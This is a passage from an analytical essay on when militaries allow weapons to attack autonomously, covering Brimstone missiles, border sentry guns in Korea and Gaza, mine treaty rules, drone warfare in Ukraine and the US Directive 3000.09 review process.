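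Missile stocks may also have mattered. The RAF quickly ran short of dual-mode missiles in Libya and at one point had fewer than ten, but it still had large stocks of the original version, so firing those saved the scarce ones. But Ritchie says the RAF watched its use of dual-mode missiles closely and almost stopped using them in Afghanistan that year. If the older missiles had been suitable for the same attacks, the RAF could have used them in Libya much sooner. The shortage probably made the Sebha salvo more attractive without being enough to justify using the radar mode near towns.

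Cost is a weaker explanation. A later parliamentary answer priced 230 Brimstones at £18.7 million, or about £81,000 each. At that price, 24 missiles would have cost nearly £2 million, which is a lot for eight vehicles. But the RAF had already paid for its old missiles, and converting one to laser guidance cost another £35,000 to £45,000.

The danger to aircrew had been the main reason for designing a missile that searched by itself. That danger doesn't explain Sebha well, because by mid-April NATO had judged that Libya no longer had a working long-range missile defence. Shoulder-fired missiles were still a threat, but they had not stopped crews from using lasers elsewhere in the country.

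General rules of engagement are the most serious rival explanation for what happened outside Libya. If the rules require a person to watch every attack until impact, they prohibit the radar mode in an empty valley as well as in a market. According to UST Media, a similar rule applied in the RAF's later campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Crews had to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, so they couldn't use the missile autonomously, even in the large deserts of both countries.

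Clutter may still have been the reason for such a rule. Islamic State used pickup trucks, which resemble civilian vehicles anywhere, and a single rule for a whole campaign is easier to follow than one with exceptions for particular places. But in that case the RAF refused automatic attack even in places that might have been clear, so empty ground was not enough to make it acceptable.

The RAF let the missile's radar choose targets when they were distinctive, densely grouped, and in a place where the RAF apparently expected little else to match the target profile or suffer harm. Only one such use is well documented, and nobody has published the order that authorised it. Together, the cases do not support a broader rule of automatic targeting in the desert and human control in towns.

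### Neutral boats beside the kill box

MBDA has also tested the radar mode with neutral vessels nearby. In a May 2013 trial of a naval version, it fired three Brimstones at a group of small boats. According to an MBDA statement that Think Defence quotes, the missiles hit three boats inside a kill box, including one that was moving, and did not damage the neutral vessels.

If the neutral vessels were outside the box, the trial showed that the missiles kept to a boundary, not that they could distinguish an attacker's boat from a fishing boat. A boundary can make automatic attack safer in crowded coastal waters, as long as neutral boats stay on their side of it while the missiles are in flight. Three missiles are also too few to measure how often one would choose the wrong target.

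### Brimstone in Ukraine

Britain began supplying Brimstones to Ukraine in 2022. Reports and video of their use appeared that May, and a parliamentary answer in July confirmed that Britain had sent both the standard and naval versions. Video later that year showed that Britain had also sent the newer Brimstone 2. Think Defence reports that Ukrainian crews fired the missiles from a truck, using a launcher like the one in earlier trials.

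Firing from a truck makes it harder for the crew to mark the target, because a tank several kilometres away will often be out of sight. A soldier closer to the tank or a drone with a laser could mark it instead. The RAF used a laser operator on the ground in its trials of Brimstone 2. Otherwise the crew could rely on the missile's radar search, which its designers intended for use against massed Soviet tanks.

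There is no public information on which of these methods Ukrainian crews normally use. The videos show the crews firing the missiles, but a launch looks much the same whether or not someone is pointing a laser at the target. If the crews used the radar alone, they would have needed to keep their own vehicles out of the search area, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks.

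## Land cleared of civilians: border guns, minefields and the front line in Ukraine

The missiles at Sebha searched only briefly, so whoever judged the ground clear had to predict just a short time ahead. A border gun or a minefield stays in place for years, and an army that wants the ground clear has to keep people out for that long. South Korea and Israel have both built guns that can detect people automatically, for use over ground closed to civilians. As far as anyone has shown, a soldier still had to decide to fire.

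### What the guns could do and what their users allowed

In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry gun in the world. All three use ordinary and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier.

| Gun | What it could reportedly do by itself | What its users allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 (Samsung, South Korea) | Detect people and recognise raised arms as surrender; accounts differ on firing | An operator, with a commander, decides whether to fire |
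| Sentry Tech (Rafael, Israel) | Detect people and alert an operator | An operator decides whether to fire |
| Super aEgis II (DODAAM, South Korea) | Detect, warn and shoot | An operator enters a password and fires by hand |

The clearest case is the Super aEgis II, which DODAAM designed to do everything by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes, including a fully automatic one, and says every current user has chosen the mode in which a person fires. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites, where strangers should be rare.

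People still disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) notes that the head of Samsung's design team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which implies that the robot could make it. A company spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically. Velez-Green suspects that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to an automatic mode, given the bad publicity. But Human Rights Watch (2012) called the gun only a precursor to autonomous weapons and said that it fired if a human gave the command, even though the group was campaigning against such weapons and had reason to point to a working example.

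Sources also disagree on whether the gun was ever deployed in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Koreas, about 240 km long and 4 km wide. AFP's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reports that the army installed one at a guard post there in June 2010. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that nobody ever fielded one in the zone, because the 1953 armistice prohibits it.

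The armistice is a poor explanation for the absence of automatic guns, because it does not seem to have kept out other guns. Michael Bosack, a former official of the UN Command commission that oversees the armistice, reports that South Korea has since put remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns into the zone (Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*).

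### Crossing a line as evidence of hostility

Velez-Green calls the DMZ a "controlled environment" because it is heavily fortified and, he says, contains no civilians. Most North Korean refugees leave through China instead, so he reasons that anyone who gets within range of the SGR-A1 gun is probably a combatant. He says Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the zone as an enemy.

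The target profile was in effect "a person, in this place". The cameras could detect a person but not hostility, so the person's location was treated as evidence of it. Velez-Green accepts that this approach would fail on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross are no military threat.

Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a further check, in which the gun uses voice recognition to check for an access code. According to AFP, the operator could order the gun to fire if he could not identify an intruder. The check protects South Korean patrols, who would know the code, but does little for the civilians most likely to walk into the gun's range, such as a North Korean farmer trying to escape.

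The Korea Times' *1 NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026) reports four crossings into the South by North Koreans in about a year, none of them an attack. The latest, in June 2026, was by a soldier who reportedly wanted to defect. Another was by a staff sergeant who also wanted to defect, and the other two were by civilians, one of whom South Koreans rescued from a river estuary.

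That count leaves out soldiers who crossed and went back. In August 2026 South Korean troops fired warning shots at a group of North Korean soldiers, who then returned to their own side (The Korea Times, *S. Korean military fires warning shots after N. Korean troops briefly cross*, 2026). Bosack adds that North Korean soldiers do manual work in the zone, and that their axes and other tools can look like small arms on a thermal camera.

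People also get past the restrictions on the southern side of the border. In October 2026 the authorities detained a woman who they suspect had reached a front-line outpost and tampered with sensors on the border fence over two days. The Korea Times' *Woman in military custody over unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border area* (2026) reports that they did not suspect her of spying. A month later police were holding a North Korean defector who had entered the restricted area, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border* (2026). Both had entered the closed belt south of the DMZ, so a gun pointing north might never have detected them. Civilians also live inside the DMZ, in the farming village of Daeseong-dong in its southern half.

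Only a few wandering civilians and defectors enter the DMZ's 960 square kilometres each year, so the density of ambiguous objects is very low. But attackers are even rarer in peacetime, so most of the people a gun detected would be people it should not shoot. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had the same problem with friendly jets. If North Korea invaded, thousands of attackers would cross the DMZ, and the assumption that anyone there was an enemy would be nearly right. The accuracy of that assumption depends more on whether there is a war than on how many civilians are present.

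### The strip beside the Gaza fence

Israel's Sentry Tech guns have seen more use. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) says a remote operator would authorise each attack, although it opens by describing sensors that would shoot anything entering a 60-kilometre stretch of border. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* also reports that a human had to activate and fire the gun. Cook's *Israel’s Video Game Killing Technology* describes guns on watchtowers every few hundred metres, which soldiers in a distant operations room aim with a joystick. It reports that the army admitted killing at least two Palestinians with them.

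Two Israeli officials justified the guns in different ways. One, quoted in Defense Industry Daily, said that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence." On that view, anyone near the fence is suspect. The other told the news site Ynet that soldiers using the system would be able to tell terrorists from innocent civilians (Greenberg, in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza*). They would not need to if the strip really had no civilians in it.

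It did have civilians in it, many of them farmers. *Between the Fence and a Hard Place* (2010), by the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, estimated that Israel's restrictions on land and sea access affected nearly 180,000 people. At their widest, the land restrictions included a no-go area up to 500 metres from the fence and a "high risk area" up to 1,500 metres, according to OCHA's *The humanitarian impact of restrictions on access to land near the perimeter*. OCHA based the outer limit on what Palestinians thought was dangerous. That limit matches the range of a heavy machine gun, which Defense Industry Daily puts at 1 to 1.5 km. A strip 1,500 metres deep along 60 km of fence covers 90 square kilometres, about a quarter of the Gaza Strip.

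According to OCHA (2018), Israel had not officially announced or marked the extent of the forbidden area. Farmers treated a road that Hamas had built in 2015, some 200 to 300 metres from the fence, as the boundary. A few worked as close as 100 metres, in some cases after the ICRC had coordinated their access. A farmer with coordinated access could therefore be closer to the fence than a stranger without it, and a gun that ranked threats by distance from the fence would rank the farmer higher.

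The soldiers considered more than distance. When Harris (2016) visited the fence for the American broadcaster NPR, an Israeli soldier picked out one man as a member of Hamas. The soldier may have been wrong, but heat and movement could not have supported such a judgement. Soldiers in an observation room controlled the camera and the machine gun at that spot.

The restricted land has since grown far beyond the fence. By mid-2026 it covered about 65% of Gaza, according to a UN statement reported in Global Issues' *Expanding areas under Israeli control in Gaza increase risks to civilians* (2026). Many of the people killed had reportedly been moving through areas with no clear markings on the ground, according to DevelopmentAid's article of the same title. The statement does not attribute these deaths to sentry guns, but when a boundary is unmarked, it is hard to presume that a person who crosses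 it is hostile.

Middle East Eye, citing Israeli Army Radio, reports that the Israeli military was also preparing to put the guns at checkpoints in the occupied West Bank, which are more crowded than the Gaza fence, the only place it had used them since 2008. This is one of the few cases in which a military plans to move the same weapon from a restricted area to a busy one, and operators would still control the guns remotely, as they do at the fence. If clutter had determined the human role, Israel would probably have allowed automatic fire at least beside the fence.

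### Why a person kept the trigger

Clutter is relevant to these decisions. Buyers of the Super aEgis II feared mistakes, and both borders had people on them who were not attackers. But South Korea is not known to have allowed automatic fire even in the DMZ, which is about as clear of civilians as land gets. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that some lawyers thought automatic fire would be lawful in such a place, so the government could have found legal support for it.

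A slower threat is a good alternative explanation. The SGR-A1's gun reaches about 800 metres, which takes a person nearly ten minutes to cover walking at 5 km/h and more than three running at 15 km/h. A ship's Phalanx may have 12 seconds to respond. The SGR-A1's operator usually has time to check the picture, call out a warning and ask a commander. Velez-Green argues that waves of attackers or a sniper would not leave time for this, and that automatic fire would therefore deter North Korea better. He may be right about an invasion, but the guns are nearly always used to watch for single intruders.

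Fear of starting a war may also have mattered. Bosack wants a human to control every armed system in a demilitarised zone, partly because a wrong response to a defector or a work party could lead to fighting. A mistaken attack on the Korean border could bring artillery fire on Seoul, whereas one on a lorry in a remote desert might waste a missile.

South Korea's shortage of soldiers, however, is pushing it towards autonomous weapons. Bosack describes a government plan in three phases. Uncrewed vehicles and remotely controlled guns first join the troops in the DMZ, then operators move to a hub in the rear, and finally the systems run autonomously, with people stepping in only for incidents or problems. Those people might still make every decision to shoot. If they do not, South Korea will have accepted automatic fire because it has fewer young men, even though the surroundings are much as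 they were in 2010.

The guns also shoot at people, and many who accept automatic fire at missiles object to that. But this objection cannot fully explain why armies keep a soldier in charge of the guns, because the DMZ also contains an estimated two million mines and unexploded munitions, roughly 2,000 per square kilometre. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person triggers it, without anyone deciding at the time to attack. Mines are old and familiar, and nobody has to switch them on each morning, which may explain why armies treat them differently better than clutter or dignity does.

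### What the mine protocol requires

Mines are also where international law comes closest to making the absence of civilians a condition for using an autonomous weapon. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1996, and its parties include South Korea, Israel, Russia and Ukraine. Under Article 5, an army that lays anti-personnel mines which stay live indefinitely must:

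- put them inside an area with a marked perimeter, using durable signs that a person about to enter can see;
- have military personnel monitor the area;
- protect it with fencing or other means, so as to ensure the "effective exclusion of civilians";
- clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over these duties.

The protocol requires armies to keep civilians out, so a fence is not enough if children keep climbing through it. It also requires someone to keep checking that the area is clear for as long as the mines are there, which the 1907 rules on naval mines did not require.

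Under the protocol, an army does not have to fence off a minefield if the mines have a short life. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A civilian can still step on one of these mines on the first day. Armies must take feasible precautions to protect civilians and, when circumstances permit, warn them in advance.

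Mines that throw fragments in one direction, such as the American Claymore, are also an exception. An army may use them without a fence for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers watch the area to keep civilians out. The soldiers replace the fence, and the time limit restricts how long they have to stay alert.

Whoever lays a minefield is initially responsible for it, but that responsibility can pass to others. An army that loses the ground to an enemy attack is excused until it regains control. The force that takes the ground must maintain the fences, or build them, as far as it can. After active hostilities end, whoever controls the territory must clear or guard the minefield. While control of the ground is shifting, there may be nobody who both knows where the mines are and can safely put up a fence.

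### Fences that fail and mines that last

Fencing can keep civilians out of minefields, as it did in the Falkland Islands. Argentine forces laid thousands of mines there in 1982. British forces fenced and marked the minefields after the war, and there are no known civilian casualties from them. But the islands had only a few thousand inhabitants, most of whom could walk elsewhere, and clearance took until 2020.

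The Rhodesian army laid long belts of mines along Zimbabwe's borders in the 1970s and fenced many of them. After the war nobody maintained the fences properly, and local people took much of the wire and many of the posts for their own use. The mines went on killing and maiming people and cattle for decades. These minefields are older than the protocol, but the same thing could happen under it, because the poor farmers whom a fence is meant to keep out value its wire most.

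Even a fence that keeps everyone out of a minefield cannot stop the mines from moving. Bosack points out that heavy rain can carry mines to new positions, including mines whose location the authorities knew. The land outside the perimeter can then become dangerous even though no one has entered the minefield.

About 160 states belong to the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether, whether or not the minefield is fenced. This may mean that they reject automatic attack even on land cleared of civilians, or that they think land does not stay clear of civilians for as long as a mine stays live. The campaign for the ban relied heavily on injuries to civilians after wars had ended, which supports the second reading.

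In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. They did this because they were more afraid of Russia, not because there were fewer civilians near their borders.

### The strip along the front in Ukraine

By 2025 small drones had made it extremely dangerous to move near the front in Ukraine. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describing its "drone line" project that year, referred to a kill zone 10 to 15 km deep in which enemy troops could not move without losses. By the end of the year soldiers and journalists often put the depth at 20 km or more. A strip reaching 15 km to each side of a 1,000 km front would cover about 30,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium.

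The width of this strip depends on how far each side's drones can fly, so it grows when drones get better batteries or longer cables. The strip also moves with the front, and no treaty or fence fixes its boundary. A village that was 25 km away in spring may be inside it by autumn, even if its residents have not left.

In an article for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, the analyst Federico Borsari gives a version of the clutter explanation that could apply here. He writes that weapons with limited autonomy are "typically restricted to uncluttered environments" and suited to particular types of target. He expects automatic targeting to stay mostly where military targets are easier to tell from civilian ones. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban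 surroundings. The Ukrainian strip includes towns and the edges of cities as well as fields and trenches, which makes it harder for both accounts to be right.

### Locking on and searching

Pilots steer most small attack drones by live video. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, because the enemy jams it or hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Many Ukrainian drones now carry a small computer that can complete the attack without the link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle.

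In this case a person has chosen the target, so the drone is much like the homing missiles that the ICRC leaves out of its definition of autonomous weapons. A drone flying at 100 km/h reaches a target 500 metres away in 18 seconds, so the pilot's judgement that no civilian is nearby has to remain true only for that long after the drone locks on. The drone can still make a false attack if smoke hides the vehicle and the software starts following something else.

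The person who launches a drone that searches for its own targets does not know what it will find. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had attacked vehicles without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said, based on captured drones, that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Captured drones are better evidence of what the V2U is built to do than of how often Russian units use it that way. If a drone searches for 20 minutes, the judgement that the ground is clear of civilians has to remain correct for about 67 times longer than for a drone that locks on from 500 metres, and over a much larger area.

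Jamming, more than empty ground, explains the spread of drones that steer themselves in the last stage of an attack. CSIS reported in 2025 that this automatic guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, an improvement armies would also want in crowded places. Both sides also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control. They would have had less reason to use kilometres of cable if empty ground had been enough to make automatic attack the natural choice.

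Ordinary vehicles make it harder for a drone to search for targets, because soldiers on both sides and the remaining residents all use vans, pickups and motorcycles. Fighters and civilians in Afghanistan also used similar vehicles when the RAF added a laser to Brimstone. A target profile that included every van would have to rely on location to establish who was hostile, as the SGR-A1 did in Korea.

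### Civilians under the drones

The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024. Short-range drones caused nearly a quarter of the civilian deaths they recorded in 2025.

These figures do not measure how often autonomous drones make mistakes, because most of the drones probably had pilots watching live video. Some of those pilots meant to hit civilians, and a better sensor would not have saved people whom the pilot had already recognised as civilians. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity through drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province. Many of the victims were in or near the city of Kherson, which lies just across the Dnipro river from Russian positions.

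But the figures do show that many civilians were within reach of the drones. The counts are probably too low, especially for areas under Russian occupation, which the monitors cannot visit. Ukrainian drones fly mostly over that side of the front, so the evidence is weakest for the civilians whom Ukraine's searching drones would endanger.

Even a very low density of civilians matters when armies use many drones. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one civilian van per 100 square kilometres, and that each drone searches one square kilometre and would attack half of the civilian vans it meets. Each flight then has at most a 0.5% chance of ending in an attack on a civilian van, which a commander might accept. Over 10,000 flights, the drones would attack as many as 50 vans. Ukraine and Russia each use far more than 10,000 drones a year, though most of them do not search for their own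 targets.

### Who says the strip is empty

Ukrainian regional authorities order evacuations in government-held areas, but an order does not mean that all civilians have left. Officials can require families to take their children out, but adults can usually refuse to go, and many older people do. Pokrovsk, a city in the east, had about 60,000 inhabitants before the full-scale invasion. Local officials estimated that about 1,200 people, 2% of that number, were still there in late October 2025, when Russian troops were already inside the city.

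Under the law of war, people who ignore an order to leave are still civilians. The order may help an attacker show that it took precautions, but it doesn't make it lawful to treat those who remain as fighters. When one side evacuates an area, the other side learns very little about who stayed. A Russian drone unit has no access to Ukrainian lists of residents, and Ukrainian units know even less about who is left in an occupied village.

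Reconnaissance drones watch many roads for most of the day, and a crew that has seen only soldiers on a track for a week has some evidence that only soldiers use it. The crew has much less evidence about who is in the cellars where many of the remaining residents shelter, or when one of them will come out to fetch water.

The drones also slow the evacuation meant to empty the strip. Police and volunteers drive in to fetch people who have changed their minds about staying, and drones have attacked their vehicles. As the danger grows, fewer drivers can make the trip, so some people who now want to leave have to stay. Those who get out travel in vans, on roads that the army also uses.

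## Who approves the surroundings: the United States procedure

Nobody along the Ukrainian front has the job of declaring an area clear of civilians. The United States has had a written procedure for approving autonomous weapons since 2012, and several of its steps require someone to consider where the weapon will operate.

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that spends up to 30 minutes searching 50 square kilometres for lorry-mounted missile launchers and attacks the first one it recognises. Nobody watches it after launch. The Army plans to use it in thinly populated desert. Three years after the first units receive it, a commander wants to launch it over farmland at the edge of a town.

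### The directive and the order to update it

Directive 3000.09 sets out the procedure. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version. The revision added a flow chart of decisions and a working group to help officials through them, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

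The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the steps below come from the 2023 text.

President Trump's memorandum also requires military AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That standard would be hard for the Army's drone to meet. In the radar tests of vehicle recognition, a network trained on bare ground correctly identified fewer than a quarter of vehicles in cluttered scenes.

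### The belief that a human must approve each attack

Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that American policy requires a human to approve every attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, had already called the belief that it requires a human in the loop a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required*. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and he says his office left it out on purpose. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they can do before launch. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that looks for its own target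 where no radio link works. He counts two human judgements, the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch, although nobody can overrule the missile afterwards.

Both people decide before the missile's seeker has detected anything. They can judge what kind of target the seeker will look for and what else is likely to be in the area, but not whether a particular object is the right target. A mistake about the surroundings therefore matters more than it would if someone approved each shot.

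Horowitz accepts a version of the clutter explanation. His rule of thumb, which has no equivalent in the directive, is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well without reducing human accountability. He thinks it would be easier to demonstrate a weapon that attacks ships or aircraft than one that attacks individual people, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it could encounter so many different things.

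### Exemptions that depend on purpose

The most demanding step is the senior review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before units receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

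Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons for the local defence of bases with people on them, or of crewed ships and vehicles, against objects that arrive too fast or in too great a number;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects;
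- weapons that apply non-lethal and non-physical force to objects, for example by jamming them.

None of these exemptions mentions clutter. A supervised C-RAM gun shooting at mortar bombs over Baghdad is exempt, but a drone that hunts warships by itself in the middle of the Pacific needs the full review. If the Pentagon had based its exemptions on empty surroundings, they would probably cover the drone and not the gun.

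The exemption for crewed ships and bases combines four of the rival explanations for why states accept autonomous weapons. To qualify, a weapon must attack objects, defend something and have a person supervising it, and the incoming attack must be hard for people to handle unaided. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained this exemption on much the same terms. According to Horowitz, the exemption exists because such defences have been around for decades and the ordinary checks are good enough for them.

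Clutter may still have some indirect influence, since a gun that fires only at fast objects close to a ship has few things to confuse with its target. But the 2023 text also exempts networked defences in which the weapon is away from the base it protects and could be in a suburb. An exemption is also weaker evidence than a prohibition would be, because the Pentagon can approve weapons outside the exempt groups.

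The directive does not apply to mines. If the Pentagon treats the Hammerhead as a mine, as the Navy does when it orders more of them, the weapon does not have to go through the senior review. Yet a judgement about a weapon's surroundings goes out of date especially badly when the weapon waits in the water for months.

### Clutter in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon

The Army's drone is not exempt, because it is unsupervised and does not defend anything. But the Army might avoid the review by having a crew select the target. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing munitions that find their target after launch, if crews follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are the selected ones. The basket is the area the seeker can sense when it switches on. Crews may select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of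 a certain model.

Clutter matters a great deal to this definition. Suppose scouts watch three launchers leave a depot, and a crew selects those three and sends the drone to the spot within a minute. On an empty desert road, the seeker will sense only the three launchers. If 20 minutes pass instead, launchers moving at 60 km/h could be 20 km away in any direction the roads allow, and the drone would have to look for them among other traffic. It would then be hard to argue that a person had selected whatever the drone attacked. TASM's crews faced the same difficulty when they planned flights to keep merchant ships out of the seeker's view.

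However, the definition sets no minimum probability. A crew that does its best in heavy traffic has arguably maximised the probability even if there is still a 30% chance of an unwanted vehicle in the basket. Officials must document why a weapon falls into an exempt group before development and again before fielding, but they describe how the Army generally intends to use the weapon, not what was in the basket on a given day.

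### What the senior reviewers verify

Suppose the Army sends its drone to the senior review. Before development, the three officials must verify that the drone will complete its attacks within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and that it will stop or ask an operator if it cannot. They must also verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which is the directive's closest reference to clutter.

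Neither test includes a number. In a June letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote that the directive's procedures ensure that these weapons are "geographically delimited in use". That is correct if it means that the drone has to stay inside a defined area. The directive does not limit the size of that area or require it to exclude towns.

The directive also gives no figure for the acceptable rate of mistakes. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so someone is responsible for choosing a figure like the cap in the search-munition calculations.

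A substantial change in the intended surroundings can require a new review, but that clause is about modified versions of a weapon, and the commander who wants to fly over farmland has an unmodified drone. Another clause covers this case by requiring commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and approval. It works only if the commander knows that the drone was approved for desert and recognises that irrigated fields with farmhouses are different surroundings.

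The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon covered and the expected duration. The text does not require the Pentagon to report where the weapon would be used. War is the most likely reason for a waiver, and it is also when commanders are most likely to want to use a weapon somewhere its designers had not planned for.

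Outsiders cannot tell how the reviewers treat surroundings in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate to the risks, cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. An official declined to update that statement in 2023. If it was right, nobody used the procedure in its first seven years, either because the military was not building such weapons or because it was keeping them within the exemptions. Later in 2023, DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. A law of December 2024 requires reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so legislators may learn more than the public.

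### A realistic test of the intended setting

Testers must show that the weapon works in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". For major programmes, the Pentagon's office for operational testing approves the test plans and judges the results. The intended use determines what counts as realistic, so a desert range with some decoys and a few civilian lorries would be a fair place to test the Army's drone.

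Suppose a weapon designed to attack launchers makes 300 test flights over desert without a false attack. The testers could then be about 95% confident that it makes fewer than one false attack per hundred flights over that kind of desert. They would have learned little about how it performs over farmland, which has more lorries and where trees and walls may make each lorry harder to tell from a launcher.

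The directive partly anticipates this problem. The services must monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for more testing, and the officials who approve fielding must verify that such monitoring is in place. This monitoring could catch a gradual change, such as new villages along a desert road, but it could hardly catch a decision that a commander makes and carries out the same day.

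The testing office has also had fewer people to do this work since May 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. However, the Senate's 2026 defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS. Those reports might reveal error rates in places where nobody ran a test.

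### The lawyer's description of normal use

Lawyers examine the Army's drone twice, in a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding. The United States conducts these reviews under its own policy. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

Taken literally, those words would require lawyers to imagine every possible misuse of a rifle, so reviewers usually consider only a weapon's normal or expected circumstances. This leaves out little that matters for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it can see who is in front of it. For an autonomous weapon, the expected circumstances include a description of the place where it will be used, which usually comes from the people who want the weapon.

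The Army's description of the surroundings can make a large difference, as the invented figures for search munitions show. If the Army writes "thinly populated desert", with one ambiguous vehicle per 100 square kilometres, the chance of at least one false report over 50 square kilometres is 0.5%, compared with 39% if it writes "rural areas", with one per square kilometre.

The description can turn out wrong even if everyone involved is honest. The programme office has good reason to describe the setting narrowly, because it designed the drone for that setting and tested it there. The units that receive the drone will want to use it wherever the enemy puts launchers, and the enemy knows that launchers are safer near towns.

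A lawyer can approve the weapon on a condition, for example that crews use it only in areas without civilian traffic. The condition protects people only if it reaches the crew, through the weapon's manual or through software that rejects coordinates outside approved areas. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons, so the commander must still decide whether a particular launch is lawful, whatever the review concluded about the drone.

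### How commanders estimate harm to civilians

Commanders have a method for judging civilian presence, called collateral damage estimation. A public 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into five levels. At the first, planners check that the target is valid and draw a wide circle around it. If the circle contains no civilian or protected objects, the estimate can end there. At the next three levels, they shrink the circle by choosing a particular weapon, fuse or direction of attack. If civilian buildings are still inside, planners estimate at the fifth level how many people the attack would kill or injure.

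For that last step, planners use tables of how many people are usually found in each type of building by day and by night, with allowances for special events:

expected casualties = people per 1,000 square feet × floor area in thousands of square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the planners expect the weapon to kill or injure. In an invented example, a launcher is parked beside a 2,000-square-foot house, the table lists two people per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night, and the casualty factor is 0.5. The estimate is then two casualties by day and four by night, so the commander might attack by day or choose a smaller warhead.

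The rules of engagement for each campaign determine who may approve an attack at each level of expected civilian deaths. The rules are mostly secret, but a higher estimate generally requires approval from a more senior officer. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. The rule determined who was responsible for these strikes and may have discouraged commanders from proposing others, but it seems not to have stopped any that they proposed.

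The method starts from a known target at a known point, but neither is known when the Army's drone takes off. For example, an enemy launcher might be hidden in any of 100 equally likely places in the search area. Ninety-five are isolated, and the other five are each beside a house like the one above. At night, an attack at any one of those five would be expected to cause four casualties.

| How the planner treats the unknown location | Estimate | Who approves, if a colonel's limit is one expected casualty |
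|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 places | 0.2 | The colonel |
| Worst place the drone might attack | 4 | A more senior officer |

The public instruction was written for strikes with an aim point, so it does not settle which row is right. The ICRC's view that a user must judge every strike the weapon might make supports the second row. But under that approach, a single farmhouse in 50 square kilometres determines the estimate for the whole search, and commanders who found this unworkable would be tempted to use the average instead.

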